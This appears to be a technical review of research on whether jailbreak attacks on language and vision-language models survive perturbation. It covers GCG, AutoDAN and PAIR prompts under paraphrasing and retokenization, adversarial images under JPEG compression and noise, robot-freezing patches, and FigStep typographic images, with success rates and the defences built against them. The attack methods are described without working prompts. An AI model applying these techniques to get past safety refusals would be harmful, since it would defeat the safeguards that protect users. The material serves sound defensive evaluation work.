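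Patch edits cause more trouble because they often miss the suffix. In the example prompt, a 24-character patch can start at 217 positions, and at 117 of them it leaves the suffix untouched. Even if changing a single character always disabled the suffix, only 46% of copies would be harmless, and adding copies would make the vote more likely to fail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra get a better bound by using the patch fit for copies with little or no damage to the suffix. The fit gives a success rate of 20.8% for an untouched suffix, so the certificate counts 79% of those copies as harmless. That may be right on average if many of the attacks never worked, but it's wrong for a suffix that works reliably when left alone.

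The curves come from two 7-billion-parameter models, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend fitting new ones for each combination of model and attack. For example, success fell more slowly for PAIR's readable prompts than for GCG's suffixes, and it leveled off at a higher rate. Results also differ between studies, even for the same model families. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that attacks generally had a lower initial success rate on Vicuna than on Llama 2, whereas Robey and colleagues, using a larger Vicuna, found that GCG succeeded on it almost twice as often as on Llama 2.

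Other certificates do not assume that attacks are fragile. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* limits how many tokens the attacker may change and how far those changes may move the numerical vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. It uses placeholder tokens so that adding a suffix counts as replacing existing tokens. The guarantee therefore covers any suffix within the limits, including one optimized to survive typos.

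## Paraphrasing gibberish suffixes and readable prompts

Unlike typos, which damage a prompt without regard to its meaning, a paraphrase changes most of the wording while ideally keeping the meaning. In a 2023 test, paraphrasing disabled one kind of jailbreak found by search but left another mostly working, which suggests that not all such jailbreaks are brittle.

### Two searches, one paraphraser

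*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search that produces readable prompts. It minimizes the same loss as GCG, but it starts from a human-written role-play prompt, uses GPT-4 to reword it, and recombines words and sentences from the best-scoring versions. On Vicuna, the resulting prompts had an average perplexity of 46, compared with 1,532 for GCG's.

Liu and colleagues tested GCG and AutoDAN on Vicuna with 100 AdvBench requests, and each attack succeeded 97% of the time. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompts first, GCG's success rate fell to 6%, but AutoDAN's only to 68%. They looked at the paraphrases and found that GPT-3.5 usually discarded the GCG suffixes as garbled characters, whereas the AutoDAN prompts kept their meaning.

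Both attacks come from a search on the same loss, so optimization can't explain the gap between them. On this account, the gap comes from readability, because paraphrasing preserves only readable text.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in a different paper also called *AutoDAN*, showed that even a gradient search can produce readable suffixes. Their search scores each candidate token by a weighted sum of how probable it is given the preceding text and how much it helps the jailbreak. The resulting suffixes for Vicuna had a perplexity of 12, well below the median of 126 for real users' prompts. Some used familiar tricks, such as a fictional setting, that the search had found independently. Paraphrasing suffixes made with different weights would test the readability explanation while holding nearly everything else fixed.

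Exact wording still matters in a readable prompt. AutoDAN starts from a hand-written prompt that worked on 34% of requests to Vicuna. Its search raised the success rate by about 63 percentage points, and paraphrasing removed 29 of those points. The comparison is rough because the 34% comes from a larger set of requests, and the hand-written prompt might also work less often when paraphrased.

### How much of the suffix's effect remains

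The paraphrase defence comes from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, in which Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite prompts in at most 100 tokens. They optimized their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together, and they also measured how often each model complied with the request alone:

| Model | Request alone | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased |
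|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed the suffix's entire effect on Vicuna and all but two percentage points of it on Guanaco. Guanaco still answered 33% of the requests after paraphrasing, but it answers almost as many without the suffix. On Alpaca the suffix added only one point, so we can't tell from that result whether paraphrasing disabled it.

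*SafeDecoding* (2024), which proposes a different defence, includes a similar test on Vicuna. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 100% to 20% and AutoDAN's from 88% to 70%. It also raised compliance with plain AdvBench requests from 8% to 14%, so paraphrased GCG prompts succeeded only about six points more often than paraphrased plain requests.

These results show that GCG suffixes are brittle under paraphrase, at least on 2023 models. Paraphrasing also worsens answers to ordinary inputs, though much less. Jain and colleagues measured a drop in answer quality of about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco when GPT-3.5 paraphrased harmless instructions. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

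### New tokens, same characters

Jain and colleagues also tried a milder change called retokenization, which splits the same text into different tokens. A tokenizer builds long tokens by merging shorter pieces. If it skips some merges at random, the model may receive "studying" as "study" and "ing". Because the characters stay the same, this tests more directly than typos do whether a suffix depends on its exact tokens.

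When the tokenizer skipped 40% of merges, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. Compliance with plain requests rose slightly, to 11% on Vicuna and 33% on Guanaco. The increase in compliance from adding the suffix therefore fell from 73 to 41 percentage points on Vicuna and from 64 to 19 on Guanaco. At face value, more than half of the suffix's effect on Vicuna remained, and exact tokenization explains only part of why suffixes stop working.

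These rates are doubtful, however, because they come from a keyword judge. In *SafeDecoding*, retokenized GCG prompts succeeded 42% of the time by keyword matching, and retokenized plain requests succeeded 30% of the time. GPT-4 also scored the replies for harm, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and both groups averaged 1.58. By that measure, the suffixes did not make the replies more harmful on average after retokenization. Jain and colleagues checked by hand that their models' replies were coherent, but a coherent reply can still be harmless.

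Jain and colleagues suggest that models comply with more plain requests after a mutation because they learned to refuse normally tokenized requests and refuse less reliably when the tokens are unfamiliar. A mutation can therefore break the attack while weakening the model's refusals, which makes the attack look more durable than it is.

### Readable prompts that fail anyway

If readability were enough to protect a prompt from paraphrasing, AutoDAN's prompts should survive it on other models too. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, using 50 distinct AdvBench requests and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table compares their results for a single GPT-3.5 paraphrase with the earlier ones and includes PAIR, whose prompts are also readable.

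| Test | Target | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Vicuna | 97% → 6% | 97% → 68% | – |
| *SafeDecoding* | Vicuna | 100% → 20% | 88% → 70% | 88% → 26% |
| Ji and colleagues | Vicuna | 100% → 20% | 100% → 50% | 100% → 36% |
| Ji and colleagues | Llama 2 | 92% → 10% | 76% → 16% | 86% → 30% |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | – | 58% → 6% | 92% → 56% |

Paraphrasing cut AutoDAN's success by about four-fifths on Llama 2 and nine-tenths on GPT-3.5, so it is brittle on those models. PAIR lost most of its success on Vicuna and Llama 2 but kept 61% of it on GPT-3.5. Readability seems to help a prompt keep working after paraphrasing, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

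One possible reason is that AutoDAN stops searching as soon as the model's reply contains no refusal phrase, so the prompt it keeps may only just succeed. The hand-written starting prompt worked on only 2% of requests to Llama 2, so nearly all of AutoDAN's success there depends on wording that the search found. On Vicuna, the role-play story is more effective by itself, and a paraphrase preserves the story. This is an inference, but it would be easy to test by letting the search continue past its first success and then paraphrasing the result.

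Ji and colleagues designed their own defence, SemanticSmooth, around rewriting. Like SmoothLLM, it takes a majority vote over the responses to ten altered copies, but the protected model makes the copies itself using one or more of seven changes:

- correcting the spelling
- putting the verbs in the past tense
- substituting synonyms
- translating
- summarizing
- paraphrasing
- reformatting

A small trained network can choose which changes suit each prompt. With this network, GCG's success rate fell to 2% on Vicuna and zero on Llama 2. AutoDAN's fell to 26% on Vicuna and zero on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

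Summarizing was the most effective single change, probably because it can remove the fictional frame that makes a request look acceptable. Spelling correction cut AutoDAN's success rate from 100% to 50% on Vicuna and from 76% to 28% on Llama 2, which is more surprising because it should barely change fluent text. The vote may explain part of this drop, because it magnifies the effect of each change, as it does in SmoothLLM.

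An attacker can recover some of the lost success rate by including the paraphraser in the search. When Ji and colleagues ran AutoDAN directly against models protected by a single paraphrase, it succeeded on 60% of requests to Vicuna and 26% to Llama 2, compared with 50% and 16% for prompts made without the defence. The rise on Llama 2 is notable because AutoDAN reached only 36% on undefended Llama 2 in this experiment.

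Gibberish can also survive paraphrasing. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and searched for an input that would make it output a particular adversarial string. They found one that made the model reproduce all ten tokens. The search required access to the paraphraser's weights, which someone attacking a commercial service wouldn't have.

### Whether the paraphraser drops the suffix

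Liu and colleagues say GCG collapses because the paraphraser discards the suffix. But when Ji and colleagues read 100 GCG prompts paraphrased by Vicuna, they found that the suffix had disappeared in only 17. In the other 83, Vicuna had turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as a request to answer in Korean, as a Miltonic poem or as a software test.

These instructions came at least partly from the suffixes. Ji and colleagues showed people a model's reply to a GCG prompt and two paraphrases, one of that prompt and one of a prompt that made the same request with a different suffix. People picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some suffixes evidently contain fragments that a model treats as instructions about style or format.

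Yet the attack also mostly failed when Vicuna did the paraphrasing. With ten paraphrases and a vote, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 100% to 12%. Vicuna often preserved some of the suffix's readable content, so losing that content can't be the whole explanation. A request for a harmful text in verse is a weak semantic jailbreak, and the original string presumably had some further effect that its paraphrase lacks. GPT-3.5 may drop gibberish more often than Vicuna does, which would reconcile the two accounts of what happens to the suffix.

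### Refusing paraphrasers and unreliable judges

A paraphraser is usually a safety-trained model too. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that it may refuse a harmful prompt instead of rewording it, which adds a layer of filtering because the target model never sees the attack. The attack's success rate could then be low only because the paraphraser refused.

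Jain and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 refuse to paraphrase some prompts, and their Alpaca results give a rough idea of how often this mattered. Alpaca complied with 95% of plain requests, so if paraphrasing had only removed the suffix, the success rate should have been about 95%, but it was 88%. If refusals caused that seven-point gap, they were too rare to explain the 74-point fall on Vicuna. This estimate may be low, though, because Alpaca might reply politely to a refusal without using a refusal phrase, and the keyword judge would count that reply as a success.

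Refusals are harder to rule out in the AutoDAN test. Liu and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, and elsewhere in the paper they attacked that same version with prompts optimized on Vicuna. In those attacks, AutoDAN succeeded 71% of the time and GCG 7%, close to the 68% and 6% that survived paraphrasing. This may be a coincidence, but the AutoDAN prompts may instead have jailbroken the paraphraser, so that it answered the request and Vicuna received a finished harmful text, while the paraphraser may have refused the GCG prompts. Liu and colleagues' own reading of the paraphrases supports their explanation, but they give no counts.

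The paraphraser can also change how harmful a request sounds. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, a plan to "steal sensitive information" became a strategy to "illegally obtain confidential data". Vicuna refused the new version, perhaps partly because of the added "illegally". Paraphrasing can also soften requests, which might be why plain requests were slightly more successful after paraphrasing in *SafeDecoding*.

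Sometimes a paraphraser fails for no obvious reason. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a study of adversarial text aimed at classifiers, GPT-4o kept returning a stock line about its training data until the researchers rewrote its instructions. How a test handles such failures affects its result. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* substitutes a fixed refusal whenever the paraphraser returns an error or an empty text, so these failures count in the defence's favour.

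Keyword judges add errors of their own. Liu and colleagues compared their keyword judge with the majority opinion of five people on 50 replies from Llama 2. Both counted seven replies (14%) as successful attacks, but they agreed on only 76% of the individual replies. This means that only one reply was counted as a success by both. The judge's errors cancelled out in the overall rate here, but they might not after paraphrasing.

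Still, keyword matching probably doesn't explain the whole gap between AutoDAN and GCG, which was 62 points after paraphrasing. Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 replies by hand and found that keyword matching overstated success by 9% to 15%, depending on the model. It may have somewhat overstated how well AutoDAN survives paraphrasing. In *SafeDecoding*, paraphrasing cut AutoDAN's success rate by a fifth as measured by keywords, but its average harm score fell from 4.92 to 3.32, about 41% of the way to the minimum of 1.

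### Telling a broken attack from a refusal

A better experiment would paraphrase the request and the jailbreak text separately. This is possible for both GCG and AutoDAN because each keeps the harmful request distinct from the text that the search optimizes. For each attack that works on the target model, one would send four versions:

1. the original request with the original jailbreak text
2. a paraphrased request with the original jailbreak text
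3. the original request with a paraphrased jailbreak text
4. a paraphrase of the whole prompt

If version 3 fails and version 2 works, rewriting broke the jailbreak text. If version 2 fails, the changed request may be responsible, or the jailbreak text may work only with the request's original wording. For GCG, version 3 largely avoids refusals by the paraphraser, which never sees the harmful request. But the paraphraser also lacks context that might help it make sense of the suffix, so version 4 is still necessary.

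Researchers should also sort the paraphraser's outputs into rewrites, refusals and answers before sending them to the target model. Comparing the success rate for the rewrites with the rate for the same requests before paraphrasing would show whether paraphrasing broke the attack. A comparison with all the original requests would be skewed, because a paraphraser is less likely to refuse milder requests, so the rewrites would contain a larger share of them. Paraphrasing plain requests and sending them to a very compliant model, such as Alpaca, would show whether the paraphrases still ask for the same thing.

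*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes two useful precautions. The researchers told the paraphraser to preserve the intent of each attack, and they finalized the paraphrases before measuring anything, so they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. Length limits need the same care, because a 100-token cap would cut off the paraphrase of a long role-play prompt or turn it into a summary. Liu and colleagues followed Jain and colleagues' description but didn't state their own limit, so a length cap could explain some of AutoDAN's losses.

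### Tests since 2024

No one seems to have repeated the GCG and AutoDAN comparison on a leading model from 2026. Later work often reuses the old components. For example, *One Model Transfer to All* (2025) paraphrases with GPT-3.5 and the 2023 instruction, and its targets include Vicuna and Guanaco. *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (2026) paraphrases with GPT-4 but omits retokenization, which requires access to the tokenizer, on closed models.

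Lin and colleagues retested SemanticSmooth in 2026 on models including the newer Qwen2.5. With GPT-3.5 as the target, a later attack called AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 38% of the time against the version of SemanticSmooth that chooses its rewrites, whereas Ji and colleagues had measured zero for the original AutoDAN. Resistance to one readable attack evidently doesn't carry over to the next. Pratap and colleagues also audited defences of this type on semantic jailbreaks in 2026.

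In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), GPT-4o-mini replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds each, to make them look less like known attacks. The rewritten prompts succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the originals. The target was an older model, ChatGLM3-6B, and a guardrail blocked most prompts before they reached it. Among those that got past the input checks, 20 of 48 rewritten prompts worked (42%), compared with about 71% of the originals. The guardrail let through different prompts in the two cases, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that synonyms alone can weaken a jailbreak.

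## Adversarial images after compression, cropping and noise

Websites often recompress and resize uploaded images, and many models rescale images before processing them. If an adversarial image stops working after these changes, a defender could disable it by recompressing or resizing it.

*Seeing No Evil* includes a detailed test of this on a chat model. Li and colleagues attacked Qwen-VL, an open model from 2023 that reads images, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They compared two attacks. The baseline adjusts pixels only to make harmful text more likely, as Qi and colleagues did. The attention attack also shifts the model's attention away from the opening of its prompt, where developers put safety instructions. Li and colleagues then altered the finished images in fourteen ways and measured the attack success rate for each:

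| Change to the image | Baseline | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 66% | 91% |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 67% | 91% |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 5% | 19% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Blur, 3 × 3 pixels | 8% | 9% |
| Blur, 5 × 5 pixels | 2% | 3% |
| Shrink to 90%, then enlarge | 7% | 10% |
| Crop to 90%, then enlarge | 9% | 7% |
| Crop to 70%, then enlarge | 7% | 9% |
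| Brightness/contrast +10% | 6% | 85% |
| Brightness/contrast +20% | 5% | 25% |
| Brightness/contrast −10% | 6% | 16% |
| Brightness/contrast −20% | 4% | 14% |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each pixel value. JPEG quality runs from 1 to 100, and at 90 most people would see no difference from the original. Saving the image at that quality lowered the attention attack's success rate from 92% to 6%. Both attacks are brittle under compression, blur, resizing and cropping, but not under mild noise.

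### What the error margins leave out

Li and colleagues report each rate with a margin, such as 61.0 ± 4.9 or 6.0 ± 2.4, which they call a standard deviation. These margins match the sampling error for 100 yes-or-no results, √(p(1 − p)/99), which is 4.9 points when p is 61%. The margins therefore show how much a rate might change with a different set of 100 requests.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The baseline's rise from 61% to 67% under noise, for example, is smaller than the standard error of the difference (6.8 points). Noise can weaken a model's refusals, but this result isn't evidence of that effect. The data also can't show whether JPEG at quality 90 does more damage than a slight crop. The attention attack was clearly more robust than the baseline only under strong noise and changes in brightness.

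The margins don't cover variation between images. Each attack produces one image that is meant to work with every request, so each column probably describes a single image. Other results in the paper suggest that chance differences between searches can lower an attack's success rate by several percentage points. On another open model, LLaVA-1.5, the attention attack's average success was 72.9% with a budget of 16/255 but 64.9% with 20/255, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

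A second image might have responded quite differently to a 10% change in brightness, for example. The collapse under compression and resampling is a more reliable result because it was large and occurred with both images.

### Success without an attack

The table has no row for an ordinary photograph, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining 5% to 10% is due to the attack. The nearest substitute is a set of images that Li and colleagues got from the developers of a third attack, BAP. On Qwen-VL, these images succeeded on only 4.2% of AdvBench requests and 1.73% of requests in another set, MM-SafetyBench. If a failed adversarial image has the same effect as an ordinary picture, Qwen-VL complies with about 2% to 4% of harmful requests without an attack, and compression and resampling removed nearly all of the success that the attacks had added.

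This estimate is rough. MM-SafetyBench used a different judge and a different set of requests, including milder ones such as for financial or health advice. With only 100 requests, a measured rate of 6% could also reflect a true rate of about 3% to 12%. A small part of the attack's effect may have survived.

Still, a model that so rarely answers harmful requests without an attack is well suited to this test. LLaVA-1.5 would be a worse choice. The attention attack succeeded on it 57.3% of the time with a perturbation budget of just 4/255, which may mean that the model answers many harmful requests without any attack.

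A failed attack on Qwen-VL doesn't always end in a refusal. In one published example, the model received the baseline image with a request for harmful instructions and described a panda with its mouth open. The fall in attack success therefore shows that harmful answers mostly disappeared, but not that the model went back to refusing.

### Why mild noise does little

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these values of σ suggest, the paper's default budget of 16/255 is about 0.063, and noise with σ = 0.02 is about a third of that. But the budget is the maximum change to any pixel value, and many of the attacker's changes are smaller. Li and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.2 decibels for an image made for LLaVA-1.5 with this budget, which corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 10^(−28.2/20), or 0.039. By this measure, both attacks still worked when the noise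 was half as strong as the perturbation and mostly failed when it was about 30% stronger.

Li and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget for the transformation test, but they used 32/255 in several other experiments. If they also used it here, the typical change would be 0.075, and the noise that defeated the attacks would be only two-thirds as strong as the perturbation.

Noise leaves the perturbation in place and adds something unrelated to it. A simple model shows how little that should matter. Suppose that the attack's effect is proportional to the size of each change and that every pixel value counts equally. Qwen-VL takes images of 448 × 448 pixels in three colours, which makes d = 602,112 values. The attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up, giving a total of d × 0.039. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total is typically only √d × σ.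 For σ = 0.05, the ratio between the two is

(d × 0.039) / (√d × 0.05) ≈ 605.

The strongest noise in the table cut the attention attack's success from 92% to 19%, although under this model even that much noise should have made no difference. Proportionality must fail somewhere between σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.05. Perhaps the perturbation works only close to the image the search found.

Mild noise would be of little use to a detector such as JailGuard here, because nearly every copy would still work.

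### What compression and resampling remove

Blurring, resizing and compression change the perturbation. For example, an attacker might change a row of pixels by +16, −16, +16, −16 and so on. A light blur might replace each pixel's value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The change to a −16 pixel then becomes −8 + 4 + 4 = 0, and the +16 changes cancel in the same way. The photograph looks almost the same because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. The blur would remove none of the perturbation if the attacker had changed the whole row by +16. Shrinking an image to 90% and enlarging it again also mixes neighbouring pixels.

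JPEG compression has a similar effect. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the fine patterns most heavily. It also usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes JPEG as a defence that suppresses high-frequency noise, meaning noise that varies sharply from one pixel to the next.

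This explanation fits the Qwen-VL results for blur, resizing and JPEG, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how much of their perturbations was fine detail. One could check by splitting a perturbation into its coarse and fine parts and testing each separately. Li and colleagues suggest that the even spread of their perturbation across the image may help it withstand common transformations, but their table shows little such robustness.

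Cropping could also weaken the attack by moving the perturbation. After a 90% crop and enlargement, a point near the edge of a 448-pixel image moves by about 22 pixels. But the enlargement also mixes neighbouring pixels, and resizing alone cut success to between 7% and 10%. Shifting the image by whole pixels without resizing it would isolate the effect of position.

Darkening the image by 10% cut the attention attack's success from 92% to 16% and the baseline's from 61% to 6%. Loss of fine detail can't explain these drops. If darkening by 10% means multiplying every value by 0.9, the perturbation becomes a tenth weaker but keeps its pattern, including the fine detail. The photograph changes by much more than the perturbation does. A pixel with a value of 200 drops by 20, which exceeds the attacker's budget of 16. A perturbation computed for one photograph may work only when the pixel values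 are very close to the original ones.

Brightening also pushes any value above about 232 up to the maximum of 255, which erases the perturbation in the brightest areas. Yet the attention attack withstood a 10% increase in brightness far better than a 10% decrease, and the paper doesn't explain why. It could be a peculiarity of that one image. Running each image through the same code with the change set to zero would show whether the processing alone damages the baseline attack.

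Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the table. Li and colleagues sent images optimized on Qwen-VL to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, and the attention attack's average success rates were 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%. (The main text gives much higher figures, from 39.6% to 54.8%.) Other models often rescale images to their own input size, so it's surprising that these images worked on them at all when they mostly fail on Qwen-VL after a slight resize. The larger budget of 32/255 used for these images may have helped. The paper also doesn't report how often the three models complied when given an unaltered image, so some of those successes may have nothing to do with the perturbation.

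### Other tests on chat models

*Seeing No Evil* reports near-total failure at JPEG quality 90, but a test on the open model InstructBLIP gave a less uniform result. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) measured an existing attack, which it calls Toxic-Continuation, before and after compression. It also measured how often the model complied when given a clean image, averaging all results over three runs:

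| Requests | Clean image | Adversarial image | After JPEG 95 | After JPEG 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 62.1% | 77.9% | 75.3% | 60.8% |
| HarmBench | 56.3% | 73.7% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 63.0% | 70.3% | – | 66.7% |

On AdvBench, JPEG compression at quality 90 removed all of the increase in success rate that the adversarial image had produced, but quality 95 removed only about a sixth of it. On HarmBench, the image raised the success rate by 17.4 percentage points, and 10.4 of those points (about 60%) remained at quality 90. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* concludes that JPEG makes the attack "nearly ineffective", which is fair for AdvBench but too strong for HarmBench. On JailbreakBench, the image added only 7.3 points, so we can't tell much from the 3.7 that remained.

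InstructBLIP also complied with most requests when given a clean image, so these results are harder to interpret than Qwen-VL's.

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial patches, where the attacker alters only a small region of the image but can change its pixels by any amount. They collected 300 images that all worked on the target model, then altered a random share of the pixels in each patch. Turning enough of those pixels black cut the success rate from 100% to around 5%. Replacing pixels with random colours was less consistent, and swapping their colour channels was the least effective.

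Blacking out pixels is a much larger change than the noise added to the Qwen-VL images, so these results don't show that patches are more sensitive to noise. If 5% of the pixels in a mid-grey patch drop from 0.5 to zero, the root-mean-square change across the patch is 0.5 × √0.05, or about 0.11, which is more than twice as strong as the noise that defeated the Qwen-VL attacks.

Sun and colleagues turned this finding into a defence called SmoothVLM, a version of SmoothLLM that blacks out random pixels across the whole image instead of editing characters. With ten copies of the image, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded on LLaVA-1.5, though the defence was somewhat less effective on MiniGPT-4. Attackers who knew about the masking and included it in their search also did badly.

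Ordinary content mostly survived the masking. Depending on the settings, SmoothVLM recovered the meaning of the original picture in about 67% to 95% of cases. With only 5% of the pixels blacked out, the hidden text sometimes disappeared, which broke the attack, but the model still did not describe the original picture correctly.

These attacks only partly resemble the jailbreaks on Qwen-VL. Sun and colleagues sent each image without a typed request and counted an attack as successful if the output meant the same as a target text chosen by the attacker. The results show that the hidden target is fragile, but not whether a model would refuse a typed harmful request once the patch stopped working. Sun and colleagues also warn that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to small perturbations spread across the whole image, like those in the Qwen-VL test.

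### Optimized images that last

Several optimized images have still worked after the same kinds of changes, or much heavier ones. None of them jailbreaks a chat model, but they are evidence about whether optimized pixels are inherently brittle.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, altered photographs so that a model would describe something else, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). They then added increasing amounts of noise to the altered images. In one example, the model described an altered picture of sunflowers as a red and black bird on a tree branch. With noise of σ = 0.025, it described the bird as sitting on a sunflower, and with more noise it described only sunflowers.

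The attack therefore began to weaken when the noise was almost as large as the budget, which roughly matches the pattern on Qwen-VL. Zhao and colleagues call their images "reasonably insensitive" to noise, but they support this with examples and give no success rates.

Zhao and colleagues' search may also have built in some tolerance of noise. In its second stage, they chose how to change the image by comparing the model's answers to 100 noisy copies, with noise about as large as the maximum change allowed to the image. This favours perturbations that still work when the pixels vary a little. They saved their images as PNG files, which lose no information, because they expected compression to weaken the attack.

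Kim and colleagues provide direct evidence that a small perturbation can survive JPEG compression. They used 200,000 photographs to compute a single perturbation, with a budget of 16/255, meant to spoil the model's answers whatever the picture showed. They added it to 5,000 other photographs and asked each model to name the main object. They counted the attack as successful if the answer differed enough in meaning from the answer for the unaltered photograph. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of answers for unaltered photographs.

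The last column below gives the share of the added success that remained after JPEG compression at quality 90.

| Model | Unaltered | Perturbed | After JPEG 90 | Added success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4% | 96.4% | 88.5% | 90% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42.5% | 89.9% | 80.2% | 80% |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5% | 94.1% | 71.3% | 75% |
| LLaVA | 22.1% | 97.5% | 63.5% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4% | 96.1% | 49.3% | 46% |

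The figures for unaltered photographs come from uncompressed files, so JPEG compression itself may account for a little of the effect that remained. Even so, light compression clearly doesn't erase every perturbation of this size. This one may have survived because it had to work on thousands of different photographs and so couldn't depend on the exact pixel values of any one, though this doesn't guarantee survival, as the results for LLaVA-1.5 show.

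A jailbreak has a harder goal than this attack, which counted any sufficiently different answer as a success. The perturbation changed answers by corrupting what the model received from the image. LLaVA-1.5's score on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, fell from 80.0 to 0.3. If compression undoes half of that damage, the remaining half can still produce many wrong answers. A jailbreak must leave the model able to understand a request and write a coherent harmful reply, so a partly damaged jailbreak may achieve nothing.

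The images that best withstand these changes come from an attack on robots. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes natural-looking patches that cause a robot to freeze or move the wrong way. The patches targeted OpenVLA and π0-FAST, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, the attack success rate was still 90% on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST after JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly degrades a picture. With random noise or fewer colours, it was between 98% and 100%.

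An attack counted as successful here if the robot failed its task, but this also happened without a patch in 23% of OpenVLA's trials and 14% of π0-FAST's. An unoptimized patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 39.5%, and compression this heavy might cause some failures by itself. Han and colleagues also used a more informative measure, which was how often the robot made the particular movement the attacker had chosen. This share stayed close to its level without compression or noise. The largest drops, mostly on OpenVLA, came with JPEG at quality 10 and with the fewest colours. So the patches kept much of their control over the robots' movements and didn't just make the robots fail.

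Han and colleagues also printed a patch and placed it in front of a real robot arm. The arm froze when the patch was in view and resumed its task when they removed it. The patch therefore still worked after printing, changes in lighting and capture by a camera, which together alter an image more than a slight crop does.

Three differences from the Qwen-VL perturbations could each explain the patches' durability. The patches are plainly visible, with no limit on how much each pixel can change, so changes can far exceed 16 levels. They are also smoother than patches made by adjusting pixels directly, because the search keeps them close to what an image-generating model would produce. This leaves less fine detail for compression to remove, which supports the high-frequency explanation. The search also tested each patch in many scenes, which favours patches that still work under some variation.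 Han and colleagues didn't test these factors separately.

*Attention Hijacking* (2026) comes closer to a jailbreak, using one adversarial image to control a chat model's responses to many different questions. It reports that the image still works after added noise, JPEG compression, rotation and centre cropping. The attack directs the model's attention towards the image, as Li and colleagues' attack does, so this technique doesn't in itself make an image brittle. The images seem much more sensitive to a change of model, as the paper suggests that an attention pattern created in one model may not carry over to another with a different design.

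Getting a model to give a chosen response is still easier than getting past a refusal if the model has no reason to refuse that response. To test whether a jailbreak image can be as durable as an image that controls such a response, researchers could optimize it over compressed, blurred and resized copies of itself and try it on a model that rarely complies without an attack.

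## Harmful requests written into images

Light compression stopped the pixel perturbations from working on Qwen-VL. Compression also changes the pixels of a typographic image, but the words remain, so the attack should keep working as long as the model can read them.

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of two sets of typographic images that appear in much of the research. Each image turns a harmful question into a heading such as "Steps to do X", followed by a numbered list with blank items, in large black letters on white. A harmless typed message then asks the model to fill in the list. The researchers tried 500 questions on six open models, with five attempts each, and counted a question as a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for typed questions. The typed rate is high partly because some questions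 only asked for expert advice that models aren't supposed to give. On the seven other topics, FigStep raised the success rate on a Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 from 5.1% to 76.9%.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) puts only the key phrase of a harmful request in the image, and the typed question refers to it indirectly, for example as "this product". On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, these images raised the average attack success rate from 41.0% to 71.5%, and the rate for questions about illegal activity from 5.3% to 79.4%.

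Newer models seem to resist FigStep better. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that, without defenses, FigStep succeeds 28.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-2B and 17.5% on Kimi-VL-A3B, though differences in scoring may explain part of the apparent improvement.

### Heavy noise on FigStep images

Gong and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 100 to FigStep images for 50 of their questions. If they used the usual 0-to-255 scale, this noise was about eight times as strong as the strongest noise in the Qwen-VL test. They also added it to the images for 30 ordinary questions:

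| Model | FigStep | FigStep with noise | Ordinary questions right | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 90% | 86% | 15 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| CogVLM | 82% | 76% | 26 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
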